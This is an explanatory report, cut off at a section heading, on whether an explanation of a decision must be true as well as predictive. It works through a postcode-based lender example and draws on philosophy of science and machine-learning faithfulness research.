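# Interpretability and transparency of explanations: must an explanation be true as well as predictive?

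## What does it mean for an explanation to be interpretable and transparent?

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or why it is the way it is. Philosophers of science divide it into two parts. The *explanandum* is whatever someone wants explained, such as a planet's orbit or a bank's refusal of a loan, and the *explanans* is the set of statements offered to explain it. An explanation usually also has a *recipient*, a person or system that receives it and tries to use it.

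The recipient is easy to forget because one can write an explanans with nobody particular in mind. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) summarises two well-known theories of explanation that take the recipient's question into account. For the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, an explanation answers a why-question that contrasts possibilities, such as why the bank refused when it could have accepted. For Peter Achinstein, explaining is an act of communication, and a proper explanation supplies what the recipient asked to know, which may be much less than a full account.

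*Interpretability* is the degree to which the recipient can use an explanation to predict the thing explained, including in new cases. *Transparency* is the degree to which the explanation is true of the thing explained. When an explanation is of a decision, much of the literature on AI calls its transparency *faithfulness*, meaning that the explanation matches the process that produced the decision. "Interpretability" and "transparency" both have rival senses, but the rest of this report uses the definitions above.

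### One lender, four explanations

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. It refuses everyone who lives in a postcode on its high-risk list and accepts everyone else. Half of the applicants live in listed postcodes. The lender never looks at income, but the listed postcodes happen to be poor, so 450 of the 500 people it refuses (90%) have low incomes, compared with 50 of the 500 it accepts (10%).

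An adviser at a debt charity asks the lender how it decides. She wants to predict each decision from all 1,000 application forms, which give the applicant's address, income and date of birth. If she knows only that the lender refuses half of its applicants, she has to guess, and she gets about 500 right. Whether she can do better depends on the lender's explanation.

If the lender's answer is "refused for low income", she will predict refusal for the 500 low earners and acceptance for the other 500. She will be right about 900 applicants, the 450 low earners in the listed postcodes and the 450 better-off applicants elsewhere. But the explanation is false, because although 450 of the people refused do have low incomes, the lender did not refuse them for that reason.

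If the lender answers "refused for your postcode's risk band" but doesn't disclose the bands, the adviser has a true explanation but still predicts only about 500 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, because she knows that addresses matter but not which ones. A refused applicant given the same answer could also expect her neighbours to be refused, but she would know no more than the adviser about other postcodes. The full list of postcodes is also true, and it lets the adviser predict all 1,000 decisions. "Refused for your star sign" is false, and it leaves her at about 500 because star signs are spread evenly across postcodes.

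If all 450 low earners in the listed postcodes found better-paid work and applied again from the same addresses, the lender would still refuse them, because they would not have moved. This is a *counterfactual case*, a case like the original but with something changed, used to ask what would then have happened. An adviser who relied on the income explanation would now predict acceptance for all 500 people in the listed postcodes and be wrong about every one. Elsewhere she would still be right about the 450 better-off applicants and wrong about the 50 low earners. Her correct predictions would fall from 900 to 450, fewer than she could expect from tossing a coin.

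| Explanation | True of the lender's process? | Correct predictions out of 1,000 | The same, after incomes rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refused for low income" | No | 900 | 450 |
| "Refused for your postcode's risk band" (bands undisclosed) | Yes | about 500 | about 500 |
| The full list of postcodes | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Refused for your star sign" | No | about 500 | about 500 |

The lender's rule and the income explanation are the same in both columns of numbers. The explanation did well only because low income and listed postcodes were correlated, and the pay rises removed that correlation. So an explanation's interpretability can be stated only for a particular recipient and range of cases. The income explanation is highly interpretable over the original applicants but worse than no explanation over the counterfactual ones.

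An analyst could arrive at the income explanation honestly. With the 1,000 decisions and the applicants' incomes, but no addresses, the analyst would find that a simple income rule fits 90% of the data. Such a rule is a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and offered as an explanation of it. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, cautions that researchers often call the surrogate itself an explanation, when it is better to treat it as a tool for deriving explanatory statements. Here, the analyst could use the surrogate to derive the true statement that the lender's refusals track income, but it would be false to say that the lender refuses people because of their income.

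The income case also shows why the two conditions need separate names. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives two definitions. Tim Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, while Been Kim and colleagues define it as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. The two definitions will agree about many explanations, but the income explanation rates high on Kim's and low on Miller's, because the adviser predicts nine decisions in ten and is wrong about the cause.

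### Matters of degree

Both conditions come in degrees, and a partly false explanation can predict better than an entirely true one. Suppose the lender discloses only part of its list, enough to cover 300 of the 500 people it refuses. Everything in this explanation is true. The adviser predicts refusal for those 300 and acceptance for everyone else, and gets 800 right. Now suppose the lender discloses the whole list but falsely adds that it refuses only those residents who also have low incomes. This explanation is partly false, but the adviser gets 950 right and is wrong only about the 50 better-off people in the listed postcodes.

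Interpretability also varies with the recipient. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them), while laypeople may be more comfortable with a short list of weighted factors. A complete description of ResNet, a neural network that classifies images, would be an extreme case. ResNet has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out some ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) in *Explaining Explanations*. A printout of every parameter and operation would be perfectly accurate, and a computer could use it to predict every output, but a person could do almost nothing with it.

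Degrees of truth are harder to define. An explanation may contain several statements, some true and some false, as with the list and its invented income condition. A single statement may also be slightly or very inaccurate. A physics teacher who explains how a block slides down a ramp will often treat the ramp as frictionless, though no ramp is. This is an *idealization*, a deliberate falsehood that people keep in a model or explanation because it helps, and it is a small one if the ramp is smooth enough. The computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that faithfulness should likewise come in degrees, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view.

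### What transparency is not

Transparency is easily confused with several other virtues of explanations, including sincerity. A sincere speaker believes what she says, but her belief can be wrong. A clerk who has never seen the lender's list may sincerely but wrongly tell an applicant that her application was rejected because of her income. A sincere but false account of one's own reasons is called *confabulation*. An insincere explanation can also happen to be true. A manager who wrongly believes that the bank decides by income may invent a story about postcodes to get rid of a complainant, and accidentally give the real reason.

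Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, call the prevailing explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they produce their explanations after the fact. The phrase conflates an explanation's origin with insincerity, but these algorithms have no beliefs to misreport. Babic and Cohen object to where the explanation comes from, which is a reason to suspect it but doesn't prove it false. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) argues that an after-the-fact explanation can, under certain conditions, be just as faithful as one that comes straight from the model. For example, an investigator who reconstructed the lender's list from its past refusals would be giving a correct explanation after the fact.

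*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to the recipient, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness has become standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that the two can differ widely for language models, whose explanations can be fluent, coherent and persuasive while leaving out the computations that influenced the output. In the lender's case, the most plausible of the four explanations is probably the false one about income, since people expect lenders to care about income.

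An experiment suggests that the form of an explanation can influence people almost as much as its substance. In the 1978 study, described in *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017), Ellen Langer and colleagues had researchers ask to jump the queue at a busy library copier. When they gave no reason, 60% of requests succeeded. The rate was 94% with "because I'm in a rush" and 93% with "because I have to make copies", which told people nothing new. The result does not measure plausibility directly, because letting someone make a few photocopies is only a weak sign of having found the explanation convincing.

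An explanation's *completeness* is how much it includes of what made the difference. The partial list of postcodes is true but incomplete. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, distinguishes "soundness", how truthful an explanation is to the model, from "completeness", how much of the model it covers. Weller combines the two. He says a faithful explanation conveys a true understanding without hiding important details, and compares it to the courtroom oath to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. In that oath, "the whole truth" corresponds to completeness, and "nothing but the truth" to transparency in the sense used here.

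People have a real reason to merge transparency with completeness. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. This is right for a surrogate model, which gives an output for every input, so any relevant detail it lacks will lead to a wrong output somewhere. A sentence, however, can leave out relevant details and still be true. "Your postcode is on our list" is entirely true, though it omits how the lender drew up the list. The drawback of keeping completeness separate is that a lender with several true things to say may choose the one that suits it, and we could not object on grounds of transparency alone.

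Whether an explanation is true is a separate question from whether the decision was good. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the right answer. Rosenfeld and Richardson reserve the word "justification" for reasons why a user should accept a decision, and note that a justification need not be connected to how the system reached it. If the lender commissioned a study which found that people in the listed postcodes default more often, the finding could help to defend the list, but it would not make the explanation "refused for your postcode" any truer.

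The last of these neighbouring ideas causes the most confusion because it is also called transparency. In politics and law, "transparency" usually means openness: publishing code, data or records. Mittelstadt uses it in roughly this way, to mean information about how people design, test and govern a system rather than how the system behaves. Openness can help someone check an explanation, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the explanation to be true. Weller mentions a Bulgarian law that requires much government software to be open source, and points out that a machine-learning system consists of both algorithms and data, so access to only one may reveal little. Our lender could publish its whole program, a single line that refuses anyone whose postcode appears in a certain file, but withhold the file, which would put the adviser back at 500. The lender could also publish nothing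 and still truthfully tell an applicant that her postcode is on its list.

### How other writers use the words

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean the opposite of being a black box. It concerns how a model works, in contrast to explanations produced after the fact. One form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person could take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The rest of this report uses a newer sense of the word, in which *simulatability* is how accurately an observer who has the explanation can predict the outputs of the system explained.

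Ten years later, the vocabulary is no more uniform. Rosenfeld and Richardson combine both conditions in one word, calling a model transparent only if the user readily understands it and the explanation maps directly onto how the model decides. By their standard, the full list of postcodes is transparent, but the risk-band answer is not, because it hides the part of the rule that determines the decision. Both are transparent in the sense used here.

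Gilpin and colleagues contrast interpretability with completeness. They call a description interpretable if it is simple enough, and in familiar enough terms, for a person to understand. By completeness they mean accuracy, and they consider an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They therefore group prediction with truth rather than with interpretability. They seem to assume that accurate descriptions are the ones that predict. Often they are, but the income explanation lets people anticipate 900 decisions out of 1,000 even though it describes the lender's process wrongly.

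Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make a similar merger in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where they propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that standard, the income explanation would look largely faithful while the related inputs came from the lender's actual applicants, but not once incomes rose. Mayne and colleagues say that the validity of any such evaluation depends on the choice of cases. But if faithfulness is defined by predictive help, we have no separate word for what was wrong with the income explanation before the pay rises. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight ways researchers have made faithfulness testable, and argues that the word names a common but incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation.

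Other papers use these terms differently. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "transparency" for inspecting a system's inner workings and "explainability" for explaining how its decisions would vary with circumstances, and report that people sometimes call the two together "interpretability". Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat interpretability as a kind of transparency that concerns a model's structure, and explainability as how that structure maps onto what physicists already know. They remark that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or the value 1. That is correct in their sense, because the formula is just as easy to follow, but wrong in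 the sense used here, because anyone who used the second version to predict the Moon's motion would fail.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to an official account of interpretability and transparency. It sets out four principles for AI systems that have to be explainable. *Explanation* requires the system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. *Meaningful* requires that the intended recipients understand them. *Explanation Accuracy* requires the explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. *Knowledge Limits* requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough of its output.

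Phillips and colleagues state that a system could satisfy the Explanation and Meaningful principles with an account that has nothing to do with how it works, and that the Explanation Accuracy principle is meant to impose "veracity". They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong decision. The Explanation Accuracy principle closely matches transparency, but it leaves room for simplification. In their example, a professor of neuroscience explains a finding differently to a colleague than to an undergraduate, and a brief account may leave out detail that only an expert could use.

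"Meaningful" corresponds less closely to interpretability, because an explanation can be understood without enabling prediction. Anyone who speaks English can understand "refused for your postcode's risk band", even if they can't predict whom the lender would refuse. But Phillips and colleagues say that what counts as meaningful depends on the recipient's purpose, so an assessor could fail the sentence because the adviser wanted to make that prediction. An applicant who wanted to know only whether her income had counted against her would have less reason to complain.

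## If an explanation already predicts well, why require it to be true?

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) required a sound scientific explanation to be true and to have predictive power. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra space. Then the mercury warms too and rises, because it expands far more than glass does.

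This explanation combines facts about the case (a glass tube, some mercury, hot water) with general laws about how materials conduct heat and expand. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for such explanations. The explanandum (the statement to be explained) must follow logically from the explanans (the statements that explain it). The explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs. It must be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle. Finally, the sentences in the explanans must be true. Philosophers call this account the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful".

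Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the explanans be strongly supported by the available evidence, rather than true. They rejected this idea because evidence can change. Suppose scientists accept an explanation on good evidence, and later findings count heavily against it. Under the weaker condition, the explanation was correct and then stopped being correct. It is more natural to say that it was never correct, although people once had good reason to think it was. This is a good argument for requiring truth rather than strong evidence, but it doesn't answer someone who would settle for accurate predictions. Hempel and Oppenheim thought it obvious that an explanans must be factually correct in some way, and they didn't argue for it.

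They also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in timing. Deriving the mercury's fall and rise from laws and circumstances is an explanation if we already know it happened, and a prediction if we work it out beforehand. So they considered an explanation fully adequate only if someone who knew the laws and circumstances in time could have predicted the event. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" falls short, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Michael Scriven later objected with the case of paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, though most of them never do.

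### The flagpole and the barometer

The more serious problem for the model is that some arguments meet all four conditions and predict correctly, yet explain nothing. Suppose a flagpole is 15 metres tall and the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, which is 15 ÷ 0.75, or 20 metres. That seems to explain the shadow's length well. But we can also use the equation to derive the pole's height from the shadow and the same angle, as 20 × 0.75, or 15 metres. The premises are true, the derivation needs the law, and someone who could see only the shadow would get the height right. Yet the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height, which is 15 metres because somebody built it that way.

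The falling barometer is a similar case. If a storm always follows a sharp drop in the barometer, someone who sees the drop can predict a storm from true premises. But the drop doesn't explain the storm, because a fall in air pressure moves the needle and helps cause the storm. A defender of the model could reply that the regularity about barometers isn't a law. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel never found a satisfactory way to separate laws from regularities that merely happen to hold, and no later proposal has won general acceptance. The reply also doesn't help with the flagpole, since both derivations use the same law of optics.

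In both cases the facts in the explanans are true, and only the word "because" is wrong. Besides listing facts, an explanation makes a claim about what depends on what, and this claim must also be true. The lender's income explanation has the same fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* makes a related point about Hempel's theory, which covers only logical form and doesn't mention any physical connection between the explanans and the event. Wesley Salmon's rival account requires real processes that connect the two.

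The philosopher of science James Woodward tests whether one thing depends on another by considering interventions. On his account, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Sawing the flagpole in half shrinks the shadow to 10 metres, but lengthening the shadow by shining a lamp at the pole from a lower angle doesn't change the pole's height. Pumping air into a sealed case around the barometer will push the needle back up, but it won't stop the storm.

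Someone might reason that if the barometer hadn't dropped, the air pressure couldn't have fallen, so there would have been no storm. Philosophers call such counterfactuals "backtracking", since they reason from an effect, here the needle's movement, back to its cause. Woodward's test rules them out by changing the needle while leaving the earlier weather as it was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* give a rough condition for explanation, following Woodward. In their example, someone introduces a radioactive source, an atom decays, and a cat dies. The source explains the death if the source was introduced and the cat died, the cat would not have died without the source, and the source has some chance, however small, of killing the cat on at least some other occasions. Hempel's model for statistical laws required a high probability, so that the event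 was to be expected. Under the Woodward-style condition, the source can explain the death even though nobody could have predicted it with any confidence.

### What a true explanation is good for

A true explanation identifies what an outcome depends on, so people can also use it to work out what to change. A refused applicant who believes the income explanation may spend a year retraining for a better-paid job and then be refused again. If she knows about the postcode list, she can move to the next street or campaign to have her postcode removed. The debt adviser could forecast refusals well with the income explanation, but it would not have helped her tell a client how to get a loan.

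Truth also helps when conditions change, and people often change them by acting on the explanation. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, discusses a system that might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. The likely reason is that doctors treat them more aggressively from the start. "Asthma protects against pneumonia" would predict recoveries fairly well as long as doctors kept doing this. But if a hospital used that explanation to decide who could safely go home, it would send asthma patients home without the treatment that had helped them recover, and the predictions would fail. A hospital that knew the real reason could foresee this failure before patients died.

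Fair blame also requires a true explanation. Suppose a delivery driver is late every day because the depot always loads his van last, but his manager explains the delays by his laziness. The manager's explanation will predict each delay as long as the loading order stays the same, which might be for years. The manager is still blaming the wrong person. Even if the loading order never changes, the driver has good grounds to complain, because the manager's claim about why he was late on past days is false.

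The last advantage of a true explanation is that any conclusion validly drawn from it will also be true. There is no such guarantee for a false explanation, however well it predicts one kind of event. A regulator who hears that our lender refuses people for low income might conclude that the lender checks whether borrowers can afford to repay, and decide not to inspect it. Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion is false because the lender never looks at income. The adviser's 900 correct predictions were all about who would be refused, so they gave the regulator no reason to trust the explanation on anything else.

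### Friedman's leaves and billiard players

The economist Friedman (1966) gave the best-known defence of judging theories by prediction alone in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953. He held that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. Critics often complained that the assumptions of economic theory were unrealistic. Friedman replied that important hypotheses are bound to have unrealistic assumptions, because they explain a lot by picking out a few crucial factors and ignoring everything else.

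His first example is the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt². People use it for a ball dropped from a roof, where the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch rather than zero. He called it foolish to ask, by itself, whether 15 is close enough to zero, because the same pressure makes almost no difference to the ball and a great deal of difference to a feather. For a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, the formula fails badly even though the air is thinner there. One therefore has to judge whether the vacuum assumption is good enough by checking how well the formula predicts, rather than by measuring the air.

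He took the argument well beyond idealizations such as the vacuum. He proposed that leaves grow around a tree as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. This hypothesis predicts that leaves will be denser on the south side of a tree, unless something shades that side. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if she could estimate the angles exactly and solve the equations in her head. We don't believe she does any of this, but she wouldn't be an expert unless she could somehow get much the same results. He concluded that, over a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products, and calculated how to get the highest returns.

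This is a strong argument for using false assumptions to forecast, but it works less well for someone who wants to know what to change. A coach who took the billiard hypothesis literally might send a struggling player to a geometry class when she needs practice or glasses. The hypothesis also doesn't help predict how alcohol would affect her game, because its imaginary calculations don't depend on a steady hand.

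The leaf hypothesis has similar trouble when conditions change. Suppose a gardener turns a potted tree around in August, so that its dense side faces north. If leaves could move instantly to the best free position, the dense side would face south again almost at once. Real leaves mostly stay where they grew, and the new south side fills out over the following seasons. A defender could fairly answer that the range of cases in which a hypothesis works is part of the hypothesis, and that experience gradually reveals it, but this happens only after some predictions have failed. Someone who knows that leaves grow thicker where there is more sun can work out in advance what will happen to the potted tree.

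Friedman also preferred the explanation in terms of growth, because it belongs to a more general theory that covers many other phenomena and has survived more attempts to refute it. He denied that he preferred it for having more realistic assumptions. He and his critics therefore agree about which explanation is better, but disagree about whether it is better because it is true, or whether wider success is all we can ask of an explanation.

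As-if hypotheses are weakest when the issue is blame. Suppose two companies raise their prices together every spring, just as if they had agreed to. They may have made a secret agreement, or each may be reacting to the same rise in the cost of materials. Competition law typically punishes the agreement, not the matching prices, so a court has to know which explanation is true. One of the essay's examples shows how little a court may be able to infer from prices. If a tax on a product raises its price by exactly the amount of the tax, the market could be competitive with one kind of supply curve, or it could be a monopoly with certain costs and a certain demand.

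His defenders still have a good reply, because he wanted economics to predict the effects of "any change in circumstances" and counted unchecked claims about the past as predictions. A secret agreement would probably have left letters or witnesses, so the hypothesis that the companies colluded makes predictions about those too. If a hypothesis were right about every intervention and every undiscovered fact, there would be little practical difference between calling it successful and calling it true. But no hypothesis that people actually use has passed so many tests. People who say an explanation already predicts well usually mean that it has done well in familiar conditions, which is a much weaker reason to accept it than success on all those tests would be.

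As-if hypotheses can also be read in a way that makes them true. On this reading, "Leaves are arranged as if they sought the sun" asserts only that the leaves' arrangement matches the one sun-seeking leaves would choose. If it does match, the hypothesis is true and safe to use as a premise, provided that nobody drops the "as if". But the hypothesis then only describes where the leaves are and doesn't explain why they are there.

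### Robots and machine decisions

The as-if argument also applies to machines. Suppose a security robot patrols a corridor and waits one second at the first door, four at the second, nine at the third, and so on. A guard explains that the robot squares the door's number. An engineer opens the robot and finds that it adds up odd numbers from a stored list, as many as the door's number: 1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5. These sums are always square numbers, but the robot never multiplies anything. The guard's explanation is therefore false, yet it will never give a wrong prediction while the robot works properly, and it is easier to use. Anyone who rates explanations of behaviour by accuracy, scope and simplicity should rate the guard's false explanation above the true one.

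That is the right result for the guard, who wants to know how long the robot will stand at door 12 and can square 12 to get 144 seconds immediately. But squaring would not help the technician who has to repair the robot. If a fault changes the third number on the list from 5 to 6, the robot will wait 10 seconds at the third door, 17 at the fourth and 26 at the fifth, while the guard would predict 9, 16 and 25. A technician who believed the guard would look for a fault in the robot's multiplication, but the robot doesn't multiply. The squaring explanation would also mislead the company if it wanted to know whether the memory supplier was responsible.

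Zerilli makes a subtler case for decisions about people. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics to its physical makeup (the *physical stance*), use knowledge of how its parts are meant to function (the *design stance*), or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it should do given its beliefs and desires (the *intentional stance*). For example, a good chess player can take the intentional stance toward a chess computer by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. The player can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect the computer to choose one of the best few. Calculating the flow of electrons through the machine would be more accurate but take far too long.

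He argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to it, is often enough for judging whether an automated decision was justified. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded most of the councillors, not see scans of their brains. Neural networks are hard to understand in much the same way as brains, so he sees no general reason to demand more from a network than from an official in the same job. He thinks such an explanation can be highly idealized as long as it reliably tracks what the system does.

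He doesn't think prediction is enough. One could simulate an agent and predict its behaviour with great confidence, yet be no closer to understanding why it behaved that way. The explanation also has to give reasons in a form that a person can grasp. He uses prediction to check that the factors in the explanation were really at work, by seeing whether they would reliably lead to the same decision again. So he wants the explanation to be true about which factors mattered, but he is willing to give up an accurate account of how the system combined them.

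One of his examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. "It saw snow, so it concluded that this was a wolf" is a very rough account of what a neural network does. It is enough to reject the classifier's reasoning, but only because the network did rely on snow. If the network had relied on the shape of the ears, the same explanation would have led people to reject a good method.

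A harder example is software that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Suppose it uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, but not race itself. Zerilli accepts that explaining a high score by the prisoner's race would be somewhat misleading. He still considers the explanation valuable if it predicts the scores accurately, because it exposes a real pattern. The pattern is worth knowing about, but the statement "the scores are correlated with race" would expose it just as well, and that statement is true. A prisoner who instead complains that the software used his race will lose as soon as the developer produces the list of inputs. He might have won if he had complained about how the software uses criminal history. A reformer who asked the developer to remove race from the software would also achieve nothing, because race is not one of the inputs.

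Zerilli makes an exception for engineers who want to control, improve or repair a system, because they need to know how it works and not just which reasons fit its decisions. He also admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their real motives. This weakens the comparison between networks and officials, since the human standard he wants to apply to machines may be low.

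### Does predictive success show that an explanation is true?

There would be less need to require truth separately if successful predictions were a reliable sign of it, and people often treat them that way. When a hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals do, they conclude that it is probably true, which philosophers call *inference to the best explanation*. The philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out that "best" can mean either the *likeliest* explanation, which is the most probable given the evidence, or the *loveliest*, which would give the most understanding if it were true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely but explains hardly anything. A good conspiracy theory would make sense of every odd detail if it were true, but it is unlikely. Lipton nevertheless thought that loveliness is often a guide to likeliness.

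We can see how far apart the two can be by putting numbers on them. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, count a hypothesis as a powerful explanation to the extent that it makes the evidence less surprising. Write *h* for the hypothesis, *e* for the evidence, and P(h|e) for the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. They start from several conditions that a measure of explanatory power should meet, and prove that only one formula meets them all:

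power = (P(h|e) − P(h|not-e)) / (P(h|e) + P(h|not-e))

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 0 when the hypothesis makes the evidence neither more nor less likely, and 1 exactly when the hypothesis guarantees the evidence.

Suppose a commuter's train is late on one morning in five, so P(e) = 0.2. One possible explanation is that thieves have stolen signalling cable from the line. This happens on one morning in a thousand, so P(h) = 0.001. A theft always delays the train, so P(e|h) = 1 and P(h|not-e) = 0. The formula then reduces to P(h|e) divided by itself, which gives the theft the greatest possible explanatory power, 1. But the probability of a theft given a late train is only 1 × 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005, or one late morning in 200.

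Congestion on the line is a duller explanation. It occurs on 150 of the 1,000 mornings, and the train is late on 135 of those. Since congestion doesn't guarantee a delay, its power is slightly lower, at about 0.95. The probability of congestion given a late train is 135 ÷ 200, or 0.675. A commuter who always believed the most powerful explanation would blame thieves for every delay, although congestion is 135 times more likely on any late morning.

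Schupbach and Sprenger designed the measure for any potential explanation, meaning one that would explain the evidence if it were true, so this is not an error. They left open how explanatory power relates to the probability that a hypothesis is true. They apply the measure only to hypotheses we already know to be potential explanations. Without this restriction, a falling barometer would score very well as an explanation of the storm.

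Even people who reject the formula have reason to separate an explanation's strength from its probability, because added detail can make an explanation more illuminating while giving it another way to be false. Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, describe a woman whose smoking and asbestos inhalation both contributed to her lung cancer. They consider the explanation that mentions both causes stronger than the one that mentions only smoking. Yet it cannot be more probable, because she cannot have done both without having smoked.

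Their main objection is that formulas of this kind overlook some of the purposes of explanation. Suppose a baseball breaks a window at 65 miles per hour. Once we know how fast the ball hit the glass, learning who threw it doesn't make the break any less surprising. So naming the thrower doesn't raise the explanation's score under this formula, or under the other measures in the large family that Roche and Sober criticise. They think the fuller explanation, which goes back to the throw, can be the more powerful one. The window's owner would surely agree, since she wants to know who should pay for the damage.

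Predictive success is still evidence. The late train raised the probability of theft from 0.001 to 0.005, but theft remained improbable because so many other things also make trains late. A more distinctive prediction would be much stronger evidence. Suppose that trains are late on 2,000 of 10,000 mornings, and that thieves cause 10 of those delays. Suppose also that thieves always leave a cut cable behind, and that inspectors find one on five of the other 1,990 late mornings because of careless maintenance. If the train is late and there is a cut cable, the probability of theft is 10 out of 15, or about 67%. The theft explanation predicted both the delay and the cable, but the cable is much better evidence because cut cables are rare when trains are late for other reasons.

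A comparison like this includes only the rivals that somebody has thought of. Van Fraassen objected to inference to the best explanation on these grounds, arguing that the best available hypothesis may be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is probably true, we would need a reason to think the truth is among the candidates, and the comparison doesn't provide one. For example, if the analyst who had the lender's decisions but no addresses compared income with star signs, income would win easily, but both explanations would be false.

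One reply is that people usually have background knowledge about which kinds of explanation are worth considering. An analyst who has worked with lenders would suspect that addresses might matter, even if she didn't have them. But then her conclusion rests on her knowledge of lenders as well as on the good fit with past decisions. Schupbach, in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, addresses the related complaint that inference to the best explanation always requires us to accept exactly one candidate, although it is sometimes more rational to remain undecided. He proposes a version that allows for indecision, so the analyst could leave open why the lender refuses people.

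## How do predictive usefulness and truth come apart?

There are at least four ways for a false explanation to predict well, and at least four ways for a true one to predict badly. These problems need different remedies. If a forecaster's true explanation predicts badly because she has too few records, she should collect more, but more records won't help a reader who can't understand the explanation.

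### False causes and lookalike processes

The lender's income explanation worked because it cited something that merely accompanied the real cause. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, gives a purer example. Someone waves a wand over table salt, puts it in water and explains that it dissolved because he had cast a dissolving spell on it. His predictions about salt under the spell will always be right, because all table salt dissolves in water. To discover that the spell makes no difference, he would have to put salt in water without casting the spell. In another of Salmon's examples, a man regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills for a year and credits them with preventing him from getting pregnant.

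Successful predictions don't show whether the thing cited causes the outcome or only accompanies it. Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon. Salmon supposes that if they had any explanation, it was probably that God had put the moon in the sky as a sign for mariners. A captain who believed this could time his departures as well as one who had read Newton. The two would disagree only about cases that neither was likely to meet, such as a moon twice as far away. Its pull on the tides would be about an eighth as strong, but the captain who thought it was a sign would have no reason to expect weaker tides.

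A false explanation can also predict well if the process it describes would produce the same outputs as the real one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, points out that navigators used Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts a motionless earth at the center, until recently, although astronomers had proved it wrong long before. Navigators need to know the direction in which a star will appear at a given time, and that direction is the same whether the sky turns around a fixed earth once a day or the earth turns beneath a fixed sky. A sextant would therefore give the same readings in both cases, but a long pendulum shows that the earth turns, because its line of swing slowly rotates.

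A false description of a model can still predict its outputs on a chosen set of cases. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used two models of apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. One model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The other added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and picked 20 apartments on which the models agreed. Anyone who described the eight-feature model as "just bathrooms and floor area" would have been wrong about how it worked but would have predicted all 20 outputs correctly. This perfect score depended on rounding, which hid small differences, and on the choice of apartments, since the models disagreed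 on an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

### When the wrong model has the smaller error

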